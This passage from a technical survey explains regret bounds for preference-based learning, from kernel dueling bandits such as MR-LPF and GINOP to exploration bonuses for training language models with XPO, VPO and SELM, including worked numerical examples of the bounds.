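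Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, remove the growth with T by assuming that every suboptimal option falls short of the best one by at least Δ. Their algorithm draws one option at random, finds the option with the largest optimistic advantage over it, and asks for a comparison only if the width for that pair is above a threshold. When the width is below the threshold, the optimistic option falls short of the best by less than Δ, so it must be optimal. Regret is of order d²/Δ and the number of comparisons is of order d²/Δ², however long the algorithm runs. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, this gives a regret of 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on κ. The regret counts only the optimistic option, not the random one. The threshold also depends on Δ, which a user would rarely know.

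A linear reward is always highest at the edge of the allowed range, so the best temperature would be the hottest or the coldest. Adding the square of the temperature as a feature allows a peak in the middle, but someone has to choose such features in advance.

### Gaussian processes and the dueling kernel

Bayesian optimization searches for the maximum of an unknown function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. It uses a probabilistic model of the function to choose where to evaluate next. The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. A kernel k(a, b) gives the covariance between the values at a and b. It is typically close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones, which expresses the belief that the function is smooth.

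González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, adapted this to duels. They modelled the probability of winning a duel with a Gaussian process and used it to choose the next pair. In their experiments, much of the advantage over earlier methods came from modelling how the outcomes of different duels are correlated. The method had no regret proof, and Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, class it as a heuristic without formal guarantees.

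The later proofs place the smoothness assumption on the hidden reward. A duel depends on the difference r(a) − r(b), so the learner needs to know how the differences for two pairs are related. If r has covariance k, expanding the covariance of r(a) − r(b) with r(a′) − r(b′) gives four terms:

D((a, b), (a′, b′)) = k(a, a′) + k(b, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′).

This is the dueling kernel, which Kayal and colleagues credit to *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024). With one setting to tune and the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the difference r(0) − r(2) has variance 1.73 and r(0.5) − r(1.5) has variance 0.79. Their covariance is 1.12, so their correlation is 0.96. A duel between 0 and 2 is therefore nearly as useful for predicting the duel between 0.5 and 1.5 as running that second duel would be. Its correlation with the duel between 10 and 12 is practically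 zero. Swapping the two options of a pair changes the sign of the covariance, and a pair made of one option twice has variance zero.

The proofs assume that the reward is a fixed function with norm at most B. The function is a weighted combination of kernel functions k(·, c) for various points c, and it does not need to be a random draw from the Gaussian process. The norm is large when the function takes large values or varies quickly. The reward difference has the same norm under the dueling kernel as the reward has under k, so B bounds both norms.

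To estimate the reward differences, the learner minimizes the usual logistic loss plus a penalty on the norm, with weight λ. The solution is a weighted sum of dueling kernels centred on the pairs already tried, so the search over an infinite set of functions comes down to finding one weight per past duel. The uncertainty s(z) about a pair z is given by

s(z)² = D(z, z) − d(z)ᵀ (M + λκI)⁻¹ d(z),

where M holds the dueling kernel between all past pairs and d(z) holds the dueling kernel between z and each of them. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the part that past duels have removed. In this formula κ acts as extra noise, so a large κ makes every duel count for less. The formula contains the pairs but not the answers, which turns out to be useful.

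The maximum information gain Γ(T) is the largest value of ½ log det(I + M/λ) for any T pairs, and it measures how much T well-chosen duels could reveal about the reward. It grows like d log T for a linear kernel and like (log T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel used in the example. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions and have a smoothness parameter ν, it grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)). These rates are the same for the dueling kernel as for k.

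### POP-BO and MaxMinLCB

*Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proved the first bound on cumulative regret for this problem. Its algorithm, POP-BO, maintains a confidence set of reward functions that fit the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one. In round t it keeps x_(t−1) from the previous duel and pits it against the option x_t whose advantage over x_(t−1) is largest under the most favourable function in the set. If the algorithm settles on the best option, that option ends up duelling itself. Average regret, measured in rewards, is of order (Γ(T)·T)^(3/4).

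Pásztor and colleagues choose both options anew in each round, treating the choice as a game between a leader and a follower. For every pair, their algorithm MaxMinLCB computes a lower confidence bound on the probability that the first option beats the second. The follower is the opponent that minimizes this bound, and the leader is the option with the highest minimum. The bound can be low because the opponent is good or because the learner has little information about it, so the same rule produces both exploitation and exploration. An option beats itself with probability exactly ½, so once the leader's lower bound against every other option is above ½, the follower is the leader itself. The duel then adds no regret if the leader is the best option.

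MaxMinLCB has a regret bound of order κ²Γ(T)√T, measured in win probabilities. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, in which the learner sees a noisy score after each evaluation, can achieve √(Γ(T)·T). MaxMinLCB's bound is worse by a factor of κ²√Γ(T). This could be because comparisons are much less informative than scores, or because the algorithm and its proof are wasteful.

### MR-LPF: removing poor options in rounds

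Kayal and colleagues showed that most of this factor is avoidable. Their algorithm, multi-round learning from preference-based feedback (MR-LPF), works as follows.

1. Divide the T duels into rounds. The first has √T duels, and each later one has √(N·T), where N is the length of the round before it. The last round takes whatever is left.
2. Within a round, always duel the pair of surviving options with the largest uncertainty s(z), ignoring the answers received so far in that round.
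3. At the end of the round, fit the reward differences to that round's answers.
4. Remove every option that has an optimistic chance below ½ of beating some other survivor. Start the next round with the remaining options and no data.

A million duels take five rounds, with about 1,000, 31,600, 178,000, 422,000 and 368,000 duels respectively. The number of rounds grows only as log log T, where T is the total number of duels.

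MR-LPF gets narrower confidence intervals by ignoring the answers within a round when it chooses pairs. In POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, past answers influence which pairs the learner tries, and allowing for that dependence in the proof puts an extra factor of √Γ(T) in the intervals. Within each round of MR-LPF, the pairs depend only on the kernel, so they are independent of the answers and the intervals don't need the extra factor.

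After a round of N duels, any surviving option's shortfall against the best option, measured in win probability, is at most about c√(Γ(T)/N), where c grows with T only through logarithms. The next round has √(N·T) duels, so its regret is at most about c√(Γ(T)/N) × √(N·T) = c√(Γ(T)·T). N cancels, so every round after the first has the same bound. The first round has √T duels and adds at most √T/2. Summing over the few rounds gives total regret of order √(Γ(T)·T), the same as with scores.

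The constant κ drops out because poor options are eliminated. κ is large only if some duels are lopsided, and a lopsided duel must include a poor option. Suppose the first round is accurate enough that every surviving pair has a win probability between ¼ and ¾, so their rewards differ by at most 1.1. The slope of σ is then at least ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 for every later duel, so its inverse is at most 16/3, and the proof can use 6 in place of κ from the second round on.

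However, the first round has to reach that accuracy while its confidence intervals still depend on κ. The theorem holds only for T above some T₀, and the condition that defines T₀ implies that it grows at least like κ⁴. This is because the width of the first round's confidence intervals is proportional to κ/√N, apart from Γ and logarithms, so N has to be of order κ², and N is only √T. For rewards in [−5, 5], T₀ is more than 10²⁰ duels. The bound's growth rate is therefore free of κ, as claimed, but the theorem gives no guarantee at any realistic T when rewards are widely spread. The condition is much milder when the range of rewards is narrow.

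The constant c also includes a factor equal to the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. Going from a thousand options to a billion multiplies this factor by about 1.7, whereas the bounds for arbitrary preference tables would grow at least a thousandfold. For a continuous range of settings, the theorem as stated would apply to a fine grid of those settings.

### Rates for a Matérn kernel

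With ν = 2.5, a common choice, Γ(T) grows like T^(d/(5+d)). That is T^0.29 for two settings and T^0.55 for six. Substituting these into the bounds, without constants and logarithms, gives:

| Algorithm | General bound | d = 2 | d = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POP-BO | (ΓT)^(3/4) | T^0.96 | T^1.16 (vacuous) |
| MaxMinLCB | κ²Γ√T | κ²T^0.79 | κ²T^1.05 (vacuous) |
| MR-LPF | √(ΓT) | T^0.64 | T^0.77 |

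A regret bound that grows faster than T is vacuous, because a learner that never improves also satisfies it. POP-BO's bound becomes vacuous once d reaches ν, which here happens at d = 3, and MaxMinLCB's becomes vacuous once d reaches 2ν, here at d = 5. The bound for MR-LPF is sublinear for every ν and d, so in six dimensions it is the only one that implies the learner improves.

The exponent matters a great deal even when a bound is sublinear. For two settings, halving the average regret per duel takes 7 times as many duels under MR-LPF's bound and 25 times as many under MaxMinLCB's. Under POP-BO's bound, it takes 2²⁸ (about 270 million) times as many. These figures come from the proven bounds, and the algorithms may do much better.

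MR-LPF's rate also implies that it takes on the order of ε^(−(2+d/ν)) duels to find an option within ε of the best, measured in win probability. In six dimensions, halving ε therefore takes about 21 times as many duels. This matches a lower bound that Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher proved in 2017 for ordinary Bayesian optimization with scores, and Kayal and colleagues use the match to argue informally that their result is tight. The lower bound assumes normally distributed noise in the scores, while the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to comparing two scores with Gumbel noise.

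### GINOP: choosing both options together

The algorithms so far either pick one option and then an opponent, or narrow down the candidates and then pick a pair. Ben Yahmed and colleagues proposed GINOP (generic informative optimism), which chooses the pair in one step and works for any class of reward functions, including classes that are neither linear nor based on a kernel.

GINOP fits a reward function f by maximum likelihood and keeps a confidence set of all functions in the class whose log-loss on past duels is nearly as low. For each pair it computes ω(a, b), the largest disagreement within this set about the reward difference between a and b. It then plays the pair that maximizes

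f(a) + f(b) + ω(a, b).

The first two terms favour options with high estimated reward, and the third favours pairs whose comparison would be informative. The difference between an option and itself is known to be zero, so ω(a, a) = 0. The learner therefore duels an option against itself only when no other pair is informative enough to make up for a lower estimated reward.

Under this rule, a duel's regret is at most ω(a, b), the uncertainty about that duel. Write a* for the best option. The chosen pair scored at least as high as (a*, b), so f(a*) − f(a) ≤ ω(a, b) − ω(a*, b). It also scored at least as high as (a, a*), so f(a*) − f(b) ≤ ω(a, b) − ω(a*, a). The true shortfall of a is at most f(a*) − f(a) + ω(a*, a), and that of b is at most f(a*) − f(b) + ω(a*, b). Adding the two bounds cancels the terms that involve a* and leaves 2ω(a, b). Average regret is half the sum of the shortfalls,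 so it is at most ω(a, b). The learner therefore incurs large regret only in duels about which it is very uncertain, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

How often a learner can fit all its earlier queries and still mispredict the next one depends on the class of functions. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure this. It is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which such an error is possible at every step. For linear rewards in d dimensions it is d up to a logarithmic factor, since accurate data in d independent directions determine the function everywhere. The original definition has a drawback for duels, because Bakhtiari and co-authors proved in 2025 that it must grow with κ when taken over the whole class.

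The locally sensitive eluder dimension of Ben Yahmed and colleagues redefines a surprise as a new pair that some candidate function gets wrong despite fitting the earlier duels. Fitting means a total excess log-loss of at most ε², and getting the new pair wrong means that σ′(z)·(error)² is above ε². Here z is the true reward difference, and the error is the candidate's mistake about it. The weight σ′(z) is 0.25 at a true difference of 0 but 0.000045 at a difference of 10, so errors about exactly how badly a terrible option loses hardly count. The dimension is still about d for linear rewards and at most of order Γ(T) for kernels, with no factor of κ.

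For linear rewards, the bound on average regret is of order d√T + κd³. The first term has no κ because the learner ends up playing the best option against itself, where σ has its maximum slope of ¼. This term has the same order as the bound for a learner that sees rewards directly, and it matches the lower bound of order d√T that Li, Zhao and Gu proved for linear dueling bandits in 2024. In this sense, comparisons are as informative as direct rewards, up to terms that depend on T only through logarithms.

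The second term comes from the early duels. The slope at a played pair can be much smaller than ¼ only if the duel has substantial regret, since a large gap between two options means at least one of them is far from the best. The proof uses this to derive an inequality of the form R ≤ A + C√R, where R is the total regret, A is free of κ and C² is proportional to κ. Solving it gives R ≤ 2A + 2C², so κ remains but does not multiply √T.

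That term can still be larger for a long time. With d = 10 and κ = 22,000, κd³ is 22 million, and d√T overtakes it only after about 5 trillion duels. But the bound is a large improvement on κd√T, since it drops below the trivial limit of 10 per round after about 2.2 million duels rather than 480 million.

GINOP's guarantee is weaker for kernels. Its bound is of order Γ√T + κΓ³, and the first term alone is larger than MR-LPF's √(ΓT). With ν = 2.5 and two settings, the bound is T^0.79 + κT^0.86, so the term with κ is no longer of lower order. With six settings, both terms grow faster than T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoid this by assuming ν > 3d/2, which for ν = 2.5 allows only one setting. They tested that case and found that GINOP and MR-LPF had similar regret. For general classes of functions, no one has yet found an efficient way to compute GINOP's choices.

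### Random sampling, neural networks and sequences of decisions

Thompson sampling uses randomness instead of optimism. The learner draws a reward function at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, apply it to duels with the dueling kernel. The best challenger under a sampled function does not depend on the opponent, because subtracting the opponent's reward changes every candidate's advantage by the same amount. The paper proves that the method performs as well as ordinary Thompson sampling does with scores. Kayal and colleagues give a bound of Γ(T)√T for ordinary Thompson sampling. If that is the rate being matched, the bound for duels is also vacuous for the Matérn example in six dimensions.

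Neural dueling bandits (Verma et al., 2025) use a neural network to predict the reward. The proof applies to very wide networks, whose training behaves like regression with the neural tangent kernel. Regret is of order κ·d̃·√T, where the effective dimension d̃ plays a similar role to Γ(T). The method needs no hand-chosen features, but κ appears in the leading term again. The effective dimension can also be large. For the neural tangent kernel, Γ(T) grows like a power of T, possibly faster than √T, in which case bounds of order Γ(T)√T are vacuous.

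In some problems each option is a whole sequence of decisions, such as a robot's movements, and a person compares two complete attempts. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends the kernel approach to this case. In each episode, two policies start from the same state and take H steps each. The learner then gets a single answer, which follows the Bradley-Terry model applied to the two total rewards. The answer does not show which steps were good, and the learner must also learn how actions change the state.

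An exploration bonus is harder to define here because the learner does not know in advance which states a policy will reach. The algorithm, PROSTO, instead adds random noise to its estimated reward function. The noise comes from a Gaussian process and is largest in the directions that past comparisons have covered least. PROSTO draws noise separately for each of the two policies, and each policy takes the actions that look best under its own noisy estimate, so the two differ mostly where the reward is still uncertain.

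Pavlovic and colleagues prove that average regret over K episodes is sublinear for every Matérn kernel, which no one had shown before for comparisons of this kind. The rate is slow. For ν = 2.5, regret grows like K^0.80 if states and actions together have two dimensions and like K^0.93 if they have six. With six dimensions, halving the average regret takes about 32,000 times as many episodes. The bound also has κ as a factor, and κ grows like e^H because the total reward ranges up to H. For episodes of ten steps, κ is about 22,000, and for twenty steps it is about 485 million. Whether a better rate is possible is an open question. The techniques that give optimal rates when the learner observes scores divide the space into small regions, and they fail here because the learner cannot tell beforehand which regions an episode will pass through.

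### What the learner has to know in advance

The kernel algorithms all assume a known kernel, including its smoothness and its length scale, the distance over which rewards stay similar. Functions built from common kernels can approximate almost any continuous function, which is why Kayal and colleagues call the assumption very general. But an approximation can have a very large norm, and the confidence intervals widen in proportion to the norm bound B. A reward that jumps, as when a machine fails above a certain temperature, has no finite norm under any Matérn kernel.

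The learner also needs to know B. If the B it uses is too small, the confidence intervals can be too narrow, and MR-LPF may permanently remove the best option. A generous B is safe, but it makes a cautious learner use a larger κ. These proofs assume kernels scaled so that k(a, a) ≤ 1, which means the reward lies between −B and B, and κ is guaranteed only to be at most about e^(2B). Raising B from 5 to 10 therefore raises the κ such a learner must use from about 22,000 to 485 million. GINOP's confidence set likewise depends on a known range for the rewards. Both algorithms also need to know the number of duels T, which MR-LPF uses to set the lengths of its rounds and GINOP uses to set its confidence level.

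Finally, these results require the link function to be known, and they take it to be σ. Its scale is not a problem, since a person who chooses more consistently is equivalent to one with larger rewards, which requires a larger B. But the guarantees don't apply if its shape is wrong. For example, if annotators press the wrong button in 5% of duels, no option ever wins more than 95% of the time, whereas the Bradley-Terry model predicts a higher win rate for any reward gap above 3. No choice of rewards or B can then make the model exact.

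## Proofs for training language models with an exploration bonus

The optimistic algorithms for linear and kernel rewards all need an estimate of their uncertainty about a pair of options. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) notes that such estimates are extremely hard to compute for large neural networks, and that online methods for language models therefore did without deliberate exploration. Online DPO, for example, only compares two responses from the current model, and it can fail for a very long time if the reference policy rarely produces the best response. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed nearly the same remedy. They added a term to the DPO loss that makes the learner optimistic without estimating uncertainty. The most general of the original proofs is for Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues.

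### The XPO objective

In each round, XPO draws a prompt x and samples one response y from the current policy and a second response y′ from the reference policy. An annotator says which is better. XPO then uses all the duels so far to choose its next policy from a class Π.

Write r_π(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). By the equation behind DPO, this is the reward that a policy π implies, up to a constant for each prompt. If w_i and l_i are the winner and loser of duel i, the next policy minimizes

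α Σ_i log π(y′_i | x_i) − Σ_i log σ( r_π(x_i, w_i) − r_π(x_i, l_i) ).

The sum on the left is the exploration bonus, scaled by α, and the sum on the right is the DPO loss. Minimizing the left sum lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues describe adding the bonus as a one-line change to online DPO.

It is not obvious why making familiar responses less likely should count as optimism about reward. Take any candidate reward function r and let π_r be its optimal policy. The formula for π_r, averaged over reference responses, gives

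−β E_ref[ log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) ] = E[β log Z(x)] − E_ref[r(x, y)].

On the right, E[β log Z(x)] is the highest value of the KL-regularized objective J that any policy can reach if r is the true reward. E_ref[r(x, y)] is the value of J for the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. The difference is how much training could raise J above the reference policy's value. A policy that gives reference responses a low probability therefore implies a reward under which training could raise J a lot.

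Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy writes the best one 1% of the time and each of the others 49.5% of the time, and β = 0.1. After a few rounds the learner may have seen duels only between the other two, which fit equally well whether the untested response has reward 0 or 2:

| Assumed reward of the untested response | Possible improvement on the reference policy | Average log-probability of reference responses | How often the optimal policy writes the untested response |
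| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.43 | −5.1 | About once in a million |
| 2 | 1.02 | −11.0 | 99.8% |

Both rows have the same DPO loss, so the learner chooses the second because of the bonus. It then tries the untested response almost every time. If that response is poor, it loses its comparisons, and the DPO loss of the optimistic policy rises until the learner drops that policy.

The bonus does not determine which untested response should get the probability taken from the reference responses. If there are many untested responses, the learner may have to try many of them before it finds the right one, so any guarantee has to depend on how many there are.

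### Assumptions and coverability

The theorem for XPO makes four main assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R_max.
- The class Π contains the optimal policy π* (policy realizability).
- Density ratios are bounded. For every policy in Π and every response, the implied reward r_π lies between −V_max and V_max, so π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) lies between e^(−V_max/β) and e^(V_max/β). Developers can measure and control V_max.
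- Transitions are deterministic, which means that once the prompt is given, the model's own choices settle everything that follows.

The last condition holds automatically when a model writes a single answer, because each step only appends a token to the text. It can fail in a conversation, where the model does not control the user's next message.

Coverability measures how much there is to explore. Let d^π(x, y) be the probability that the prompt x comes up and π answers it with y. The coverability coefficient is

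C_cov(Π) = min over μ of max over π, x and y of d^π(x, y)/μ(x, y),

where μ can be any probability distribution over prompts and responses. If C_cov is small, a single distribution covers the responses of every policy in the class reasonably well. The learner does not need to know that distribution.

The best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the largest probability that any policy gives it. C_cov is therefore the sum of those largest probabilities over all responses, averaged over prompts. It equals 1 if all the policies are identical, and it never exceeds the number of policies or the number of responses. For the two policies in the table above, it is 2.0, even though one of them writes the best response 100 times as often as the reference policy does. Earlier guarantees for online RLHF without deliberate exploration depend on the ratio of a policy's probability to the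 reference policy's, which can be as large as e^(V_max/β). With V_max = 1 and β = 0.01, that is about 10^43.

However, C_cov can also be very large. When β is small, each optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one response per prompt, and C_cov is then roughly the number of different responses that the class allows to be the most likely one for a typical prompt. If any of a million responses could be the most likely, C_cov is about a million, and XPO's guarantee is no better in this respect than one for a million unrelated options. Xie and colleagues expect C_cov to be much smaller when policies overlap or are highly correlated, but they do not estimate it for a real language model.

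### The theorem

For a suitable α, XPO returns a policy π̂ that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T ),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. (Standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes.) The proof bounds the average shortfall over all T rounds, so it also shows that KL-regularized regret grows at most like √T, up to logarithms. The bound has no factor that is exponential in 1/β, which matters because β is small in practice.

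The dependence on R_max is much worse. Since κ is about e^(R_max), the factor e^(2R_max) is about κ². With V_max = R_max, C_cov = 10 and a class of a million policies, the theorem requires about 3 million duels to guarantee an error of 0.1 if R_max is 1, and more than 10^24 if R_max is 10. These figures leave out constants and the remaining logarithms.

Exponential dependence on the reward range does not seem to be intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, although Xie and colleagues say it is. In GINOP's later bound for linear rewards, κ appears only in a term without a √T factor, and *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) proposes an online RLHF algorithm meant to remove the exponential factor altogether.

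For structured rewards, C_cov can be replaced by a finer measure, the sequential extrapolation coefficient. Much like the eluder dimension, it measures how often a policy can predict past duels well and still be wrong about the next one. It is never larger than C_cov, up to a constant and a factor of log T. For rewards that are linear in d features, it is about d regardless of the number of responses, and the error is of order R_max · e^(2R_max) · d/√T.

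### The proof in four steps

The proof starts by splitting the regret of a policy π into two parts. Under the optimal policy, r(x, y) − r_π*(x, y) equals β log Z(x) for every response y, so its average is the same whichever policy writes the responses. Averaging it over reference responses and rearranging gives an exact identity:

J(π*) − J(π) = β E_ref[ log π(y′ | x) − log π*(y′ | x) ] + E[ (r_π(x, y) − r_π(x, y′)) − (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) ],

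where y comes from π and y′ from the reference policy. Call the first part the optimism term and the second the prediction error, since it measures how far π overrates its own responses relative to the reference policy's. Deterministic transitions are necessary here. If luck affected the outcome, r − r_π* would vary from one response to another, and the identity would fail.

In the example with three responses, a learner that wrongly dismisses the untested response has a regret of 0.61, of which 0.59 is the optimism term and only 0.02 is prediction error. Its predictions about the responses it writes are nearly perfect, so further duels between them would teach it very little. If the untested response instead has reward 0 and the learner wrongly favors it, the regret is larger, at 1.39. The optimism term contributes −0.59 and prediction error contributes 1.98, and the learner's next duels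 will reveal that error.

The second step shows that the bonus keeps the optimism term small. By realizability, π* is one of the policies XPO could have chosen, so the chosen policy π_t has an objective at least as low as that of π*:

α Σ_i [ log π_t(y′_i | x_i) − log π*(y′_i | x_i) ] ≤ L(π*) − L(π_t),

where L is the total DPO loss on past duels. The left side is α times the optimism term, summed over the sampled reference responses and without the factor β. It can be positive only if π_t fits the data better than the truth does, which can happen only through noise in the answers. Replacing the sampled responses by an average over the reference policy adds a small error, which the bound on density ratios keeps under control.

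Coverability controls the prediction error on the responses that π_t is about to generate. The data come from earlier policies, so a policy could be accurate on all past duels and still be inaccurate on its own next response. Let μ be the distribution that attains C_cov, and call a response new while the probabilities that past policies gave it add up to less than C_cov times its probability under μ. The probabilities that the policies give a response while it is new add up to at most 2C_cov times its probability under μ. Summing over all responses, the expected number of rounds in which the learner generates a new response is at most 2C_cov, regardless of how many rounds it runs. If C_cov = 2, for example, the learner generates a new response in at most four of a million rounds on average.

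Any other response is already well represented in the data, so an error about it would have shown up in past duels. The proof uses this to bound the prediction error in terms of the squared errors on past pairs, with a total overhead of order C_cov log T. This bound requires the opponent to always come from the same reference policy, so that the opponent's probability cancels when the proof compares new pairs with old ones.

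What remains is to show that past errors are small, using the likelihood of the answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model and realizability, π* predicts the true probability of every answer. A standard concentration argument shows that, with high probability and for all policies in Π at once,

Σ_i (distance between the predicted and true answer probabilities in duel i)² ≤ L(π) − L(π*) + 2 log(|Π|/δ),

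where each squared distance is a Hellinger distance averaged over the pairs that the learner could have drawn in that round. Covering all the policies at once is what brings in log|Π|. Adding this to the inequality from the second step cancels the losses. The bonus difference and the squared errors together then come to at most 2 log(|Π|/δ), apart from the sampling error.

These are errors in probabilities, but the proof needs errors in rewards. Because σ is nearly flat for large differences, the conversion multiplies errors by up to 8(R_max + V_max)e^(2R_max), which gives the theorem its exponential factor.

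Write M for (V_max + R_max)e^(2R_max). Up to constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the four steps give an average regret of at most

(α/β) · M² · C_cov + (β/α) · log|Π|/T.

Increasing α makes the learner more optimistic, so it explores more but is less accurate. The two terms are equal when α/β = √(log|Π|/(T · C_cov))/M, and their sum is then of order M√(C_cov log|Π|/T), as in the theorem. This choice of α depends on C_cov, which is hard to compute, so in practice α must be tuned.

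### The optimization problem

The second step assumes that XPO finds the best policy in the class in every round. This is hard even for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from the normalizing term. The normalizing terms cancel in the DPO loss, which leaves a convex function, so every local minimum is global. They remain in the bonus, where log π is concave in the parameters. The sum of a convex and a concave function is generally neither, so a gradient method can stop at a local minimum that is not global. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β shrinks, which is where exploration matters most. The problem becomes convex when β is at least about R_max, far above the values that developers use.

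The proof tolerates some optimization error. If the optimizer misses the minimum of the total objective by Δ, then Δ is added to 2 log(|Π|/δ) on the right-hand side, so the guarantee still holds as long as Δ is not much larger than that term. But the objective is a sum over all past duels. For a million policies, 2 log|Π| is about 28, so after a million duels the average loss per duel has to be within about 0.00003 of the best possible. No theorem guarantees that training a neural network gets this close.

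Still, XPO's objective is differentiable, so developers can train a language model on it directly. Most earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees require solving constrained problems that are neither convex nor differentiable. Xie and colleagues also state that the guarantee still holds if the learner collects large batches of duels and updates the policy less often, which is closer to how developers train language models.

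### VPO and SELM

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), from Cen and colleagues, arrives at a similar objective by starting from the reward. It looks for a reward function r with a low loss on the data and a high J*(r), the best value of J that any policy could reach if r were true. On its own this doesn't work, because duels cannot reveal the overall level of the rewards, and J*(r) rises with that level. VPO therefore fixes the level by requiring the average reward of a chosen calibration policy π_cal to be zero. Under that condition,

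J*(r) = −β E_cal[ log π_r(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ],

so raising J*(r) means lowering the probability of the calibration policy's responses. If π_cal is the reference policy, this is XPO's bonus, averaged over responses instead of computed from a sample.

However, VPO samples both responses from the current policy, and its guarantee is much weaker. It covers rewards that are linear in d features and lie in [−C, C], and bounds KL-regularized regret by

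e^(2C + C/β) · √(ρdT),

up to logarithms, where ρ is the largest value of π_cal(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Cen and colleagues emphasize that √T matches the rate for ordinary bandits with numerical rewards. But for C = 1, the exponential factor is about 20 at β = 1, about 160,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^44 at β = 0.01. The bound is therefore of little use at the small values of β that developers choose. XPO's exponential factor for the same range of rewards is e⁴, or about 55, whatever β is.

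VPO also has an offline version, which reverses the sign of the bonus. The learner then favours reward functions under which even the best policy gains little, and the loss pulls the policy towards the calibration policy. This pessimism makes sense when the learner can't collect new data to correct an overestimate.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents the third algorithm, SELM. Its bonus is essentially the same as XPO's, but is derived from a reward function that must both fit the data and allow a large improvement over the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues also derive the gradient of the bonus, which lowers the probability of the model's own responses with a weight of e^(−r_π/β), so it mainly pushes down responses whose implied reward is already low.

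SELM starts with a dataset that has a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt, and splits it into three parts, one per round. For each prompt, the model writes one new response, an AI judge ranks it with the two existing ones, and training uses the best and worst of the three. The trained model becomes the reference policy for the next round. The first version of the paper had no guarantee. The second adds one that follows XPO's proof, but XPO's theorem assumes a fixed reference policy and a fresh pair of responses in every duel, and SELM's training procedure meets neither assumption.

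| | Responses that the bonus makes less likely | Pair used for training | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XPO | The reference policy's | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | General policy classes, with a factor of e^(2R_max) |
| VPO | The calibration policy's | Two from the current policy | Linear rewards, with a factor of e^(2C + C/β) |
| SELM | The reference policy's, updated each round | Best and worst of one new response and two from the dataset | Added in the second version, using XPO's technique |

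The choice of pair matters a great deal. Li and Yan later proved that both VPO's sampling and XPO-style sampling can fail for exponentially many rounds.

### Random rewards instead of a bonus

XPO's proof allows almost any policy class but requires deterministic transitions. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) allows actions to have random consequences, as they do for a robot, but requires the reward to be linear in d known features. As in PROSTO, the kernel method for sequences of decisions, a person compares two complete attempts at a task.

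A bonus for uncertainty is hard to use in this setting. The learner would have to find the policy whose expected features are most uncertain, and this problem is computationally intractable even with a finite number of states and actions. Randomized preference optimization (RPO) avoids it with a form of Thompson sampling:

1. Estimate the reward weights θ from past duels by maximum likelihood.
2. Add random noise to the estimate, with more noise in directions that past duels have covered less.
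3. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for the noisy reward.
4. Duel one attempt by this policy against one attempt by the previous round's policy.

PROSTO uses a similar technique. The proof shows that in each round, with at least a constant probability, the noisy reward is optimistic, meaning that the best policy looks at least as good as it really is. This is enough to bound the regret in all rounds, but the noise has to spread about √d times as widely as the confidence set.

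Average regret, measured in reward without a KL penalty, is of order √(κd³T) up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and R_max = 10, the factor multiplying √T is about 4,700, compared with 220,000 in the κd√T bound for linear dueling bandits and about 5 × 10^10 in XPO's bound for linear rewards. The factor is smaller only because the bound depends less strongly on κ, as its dependence on d is worse than in either of the other two.

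A second version of RPO centres the noise on zero instead of on the current estimate, so the learner explores without trying to perform well. Its regret may grow in proportion to T, but the policy it outputs is within ε of the best after about κd³/ε² rounds. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can achieve both goals.

Asking a person for an answer in every round is slow, so the paper also gives a version that asks in batches. It collects pairs of attempts, keeps the same matrix V as the linear bandit algorithms, and requests answers only when the determinant of V, counting the pairs collected so far, has grown by a factor of 1 + c since the last request. This happens about d log T times. With d = 10, c = 1 and features of length at most 1, a million rounds take about 170 batches, and annotators can answer the questions within each batch in parallel. The regret bound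 rises only by a factor of √(1 + c).

Within each batch, the learner uses D-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing informative experiments, to avoid having to ask about every pair. It repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant of V, possibly the same pair several times, and stops once the determinant is as large as if it had asked about every pair once. If many pairs are nearly redundant, a few questions are enough. No saving is guaranteed in general, because Sekhari and co-authors proved in 2023 that a regret of order √T requires a number of questions proportional to T in the worst case. The algorithm of Ji and colleagues needs fewer questions because it assumes a clear gap between the best option and the rest.

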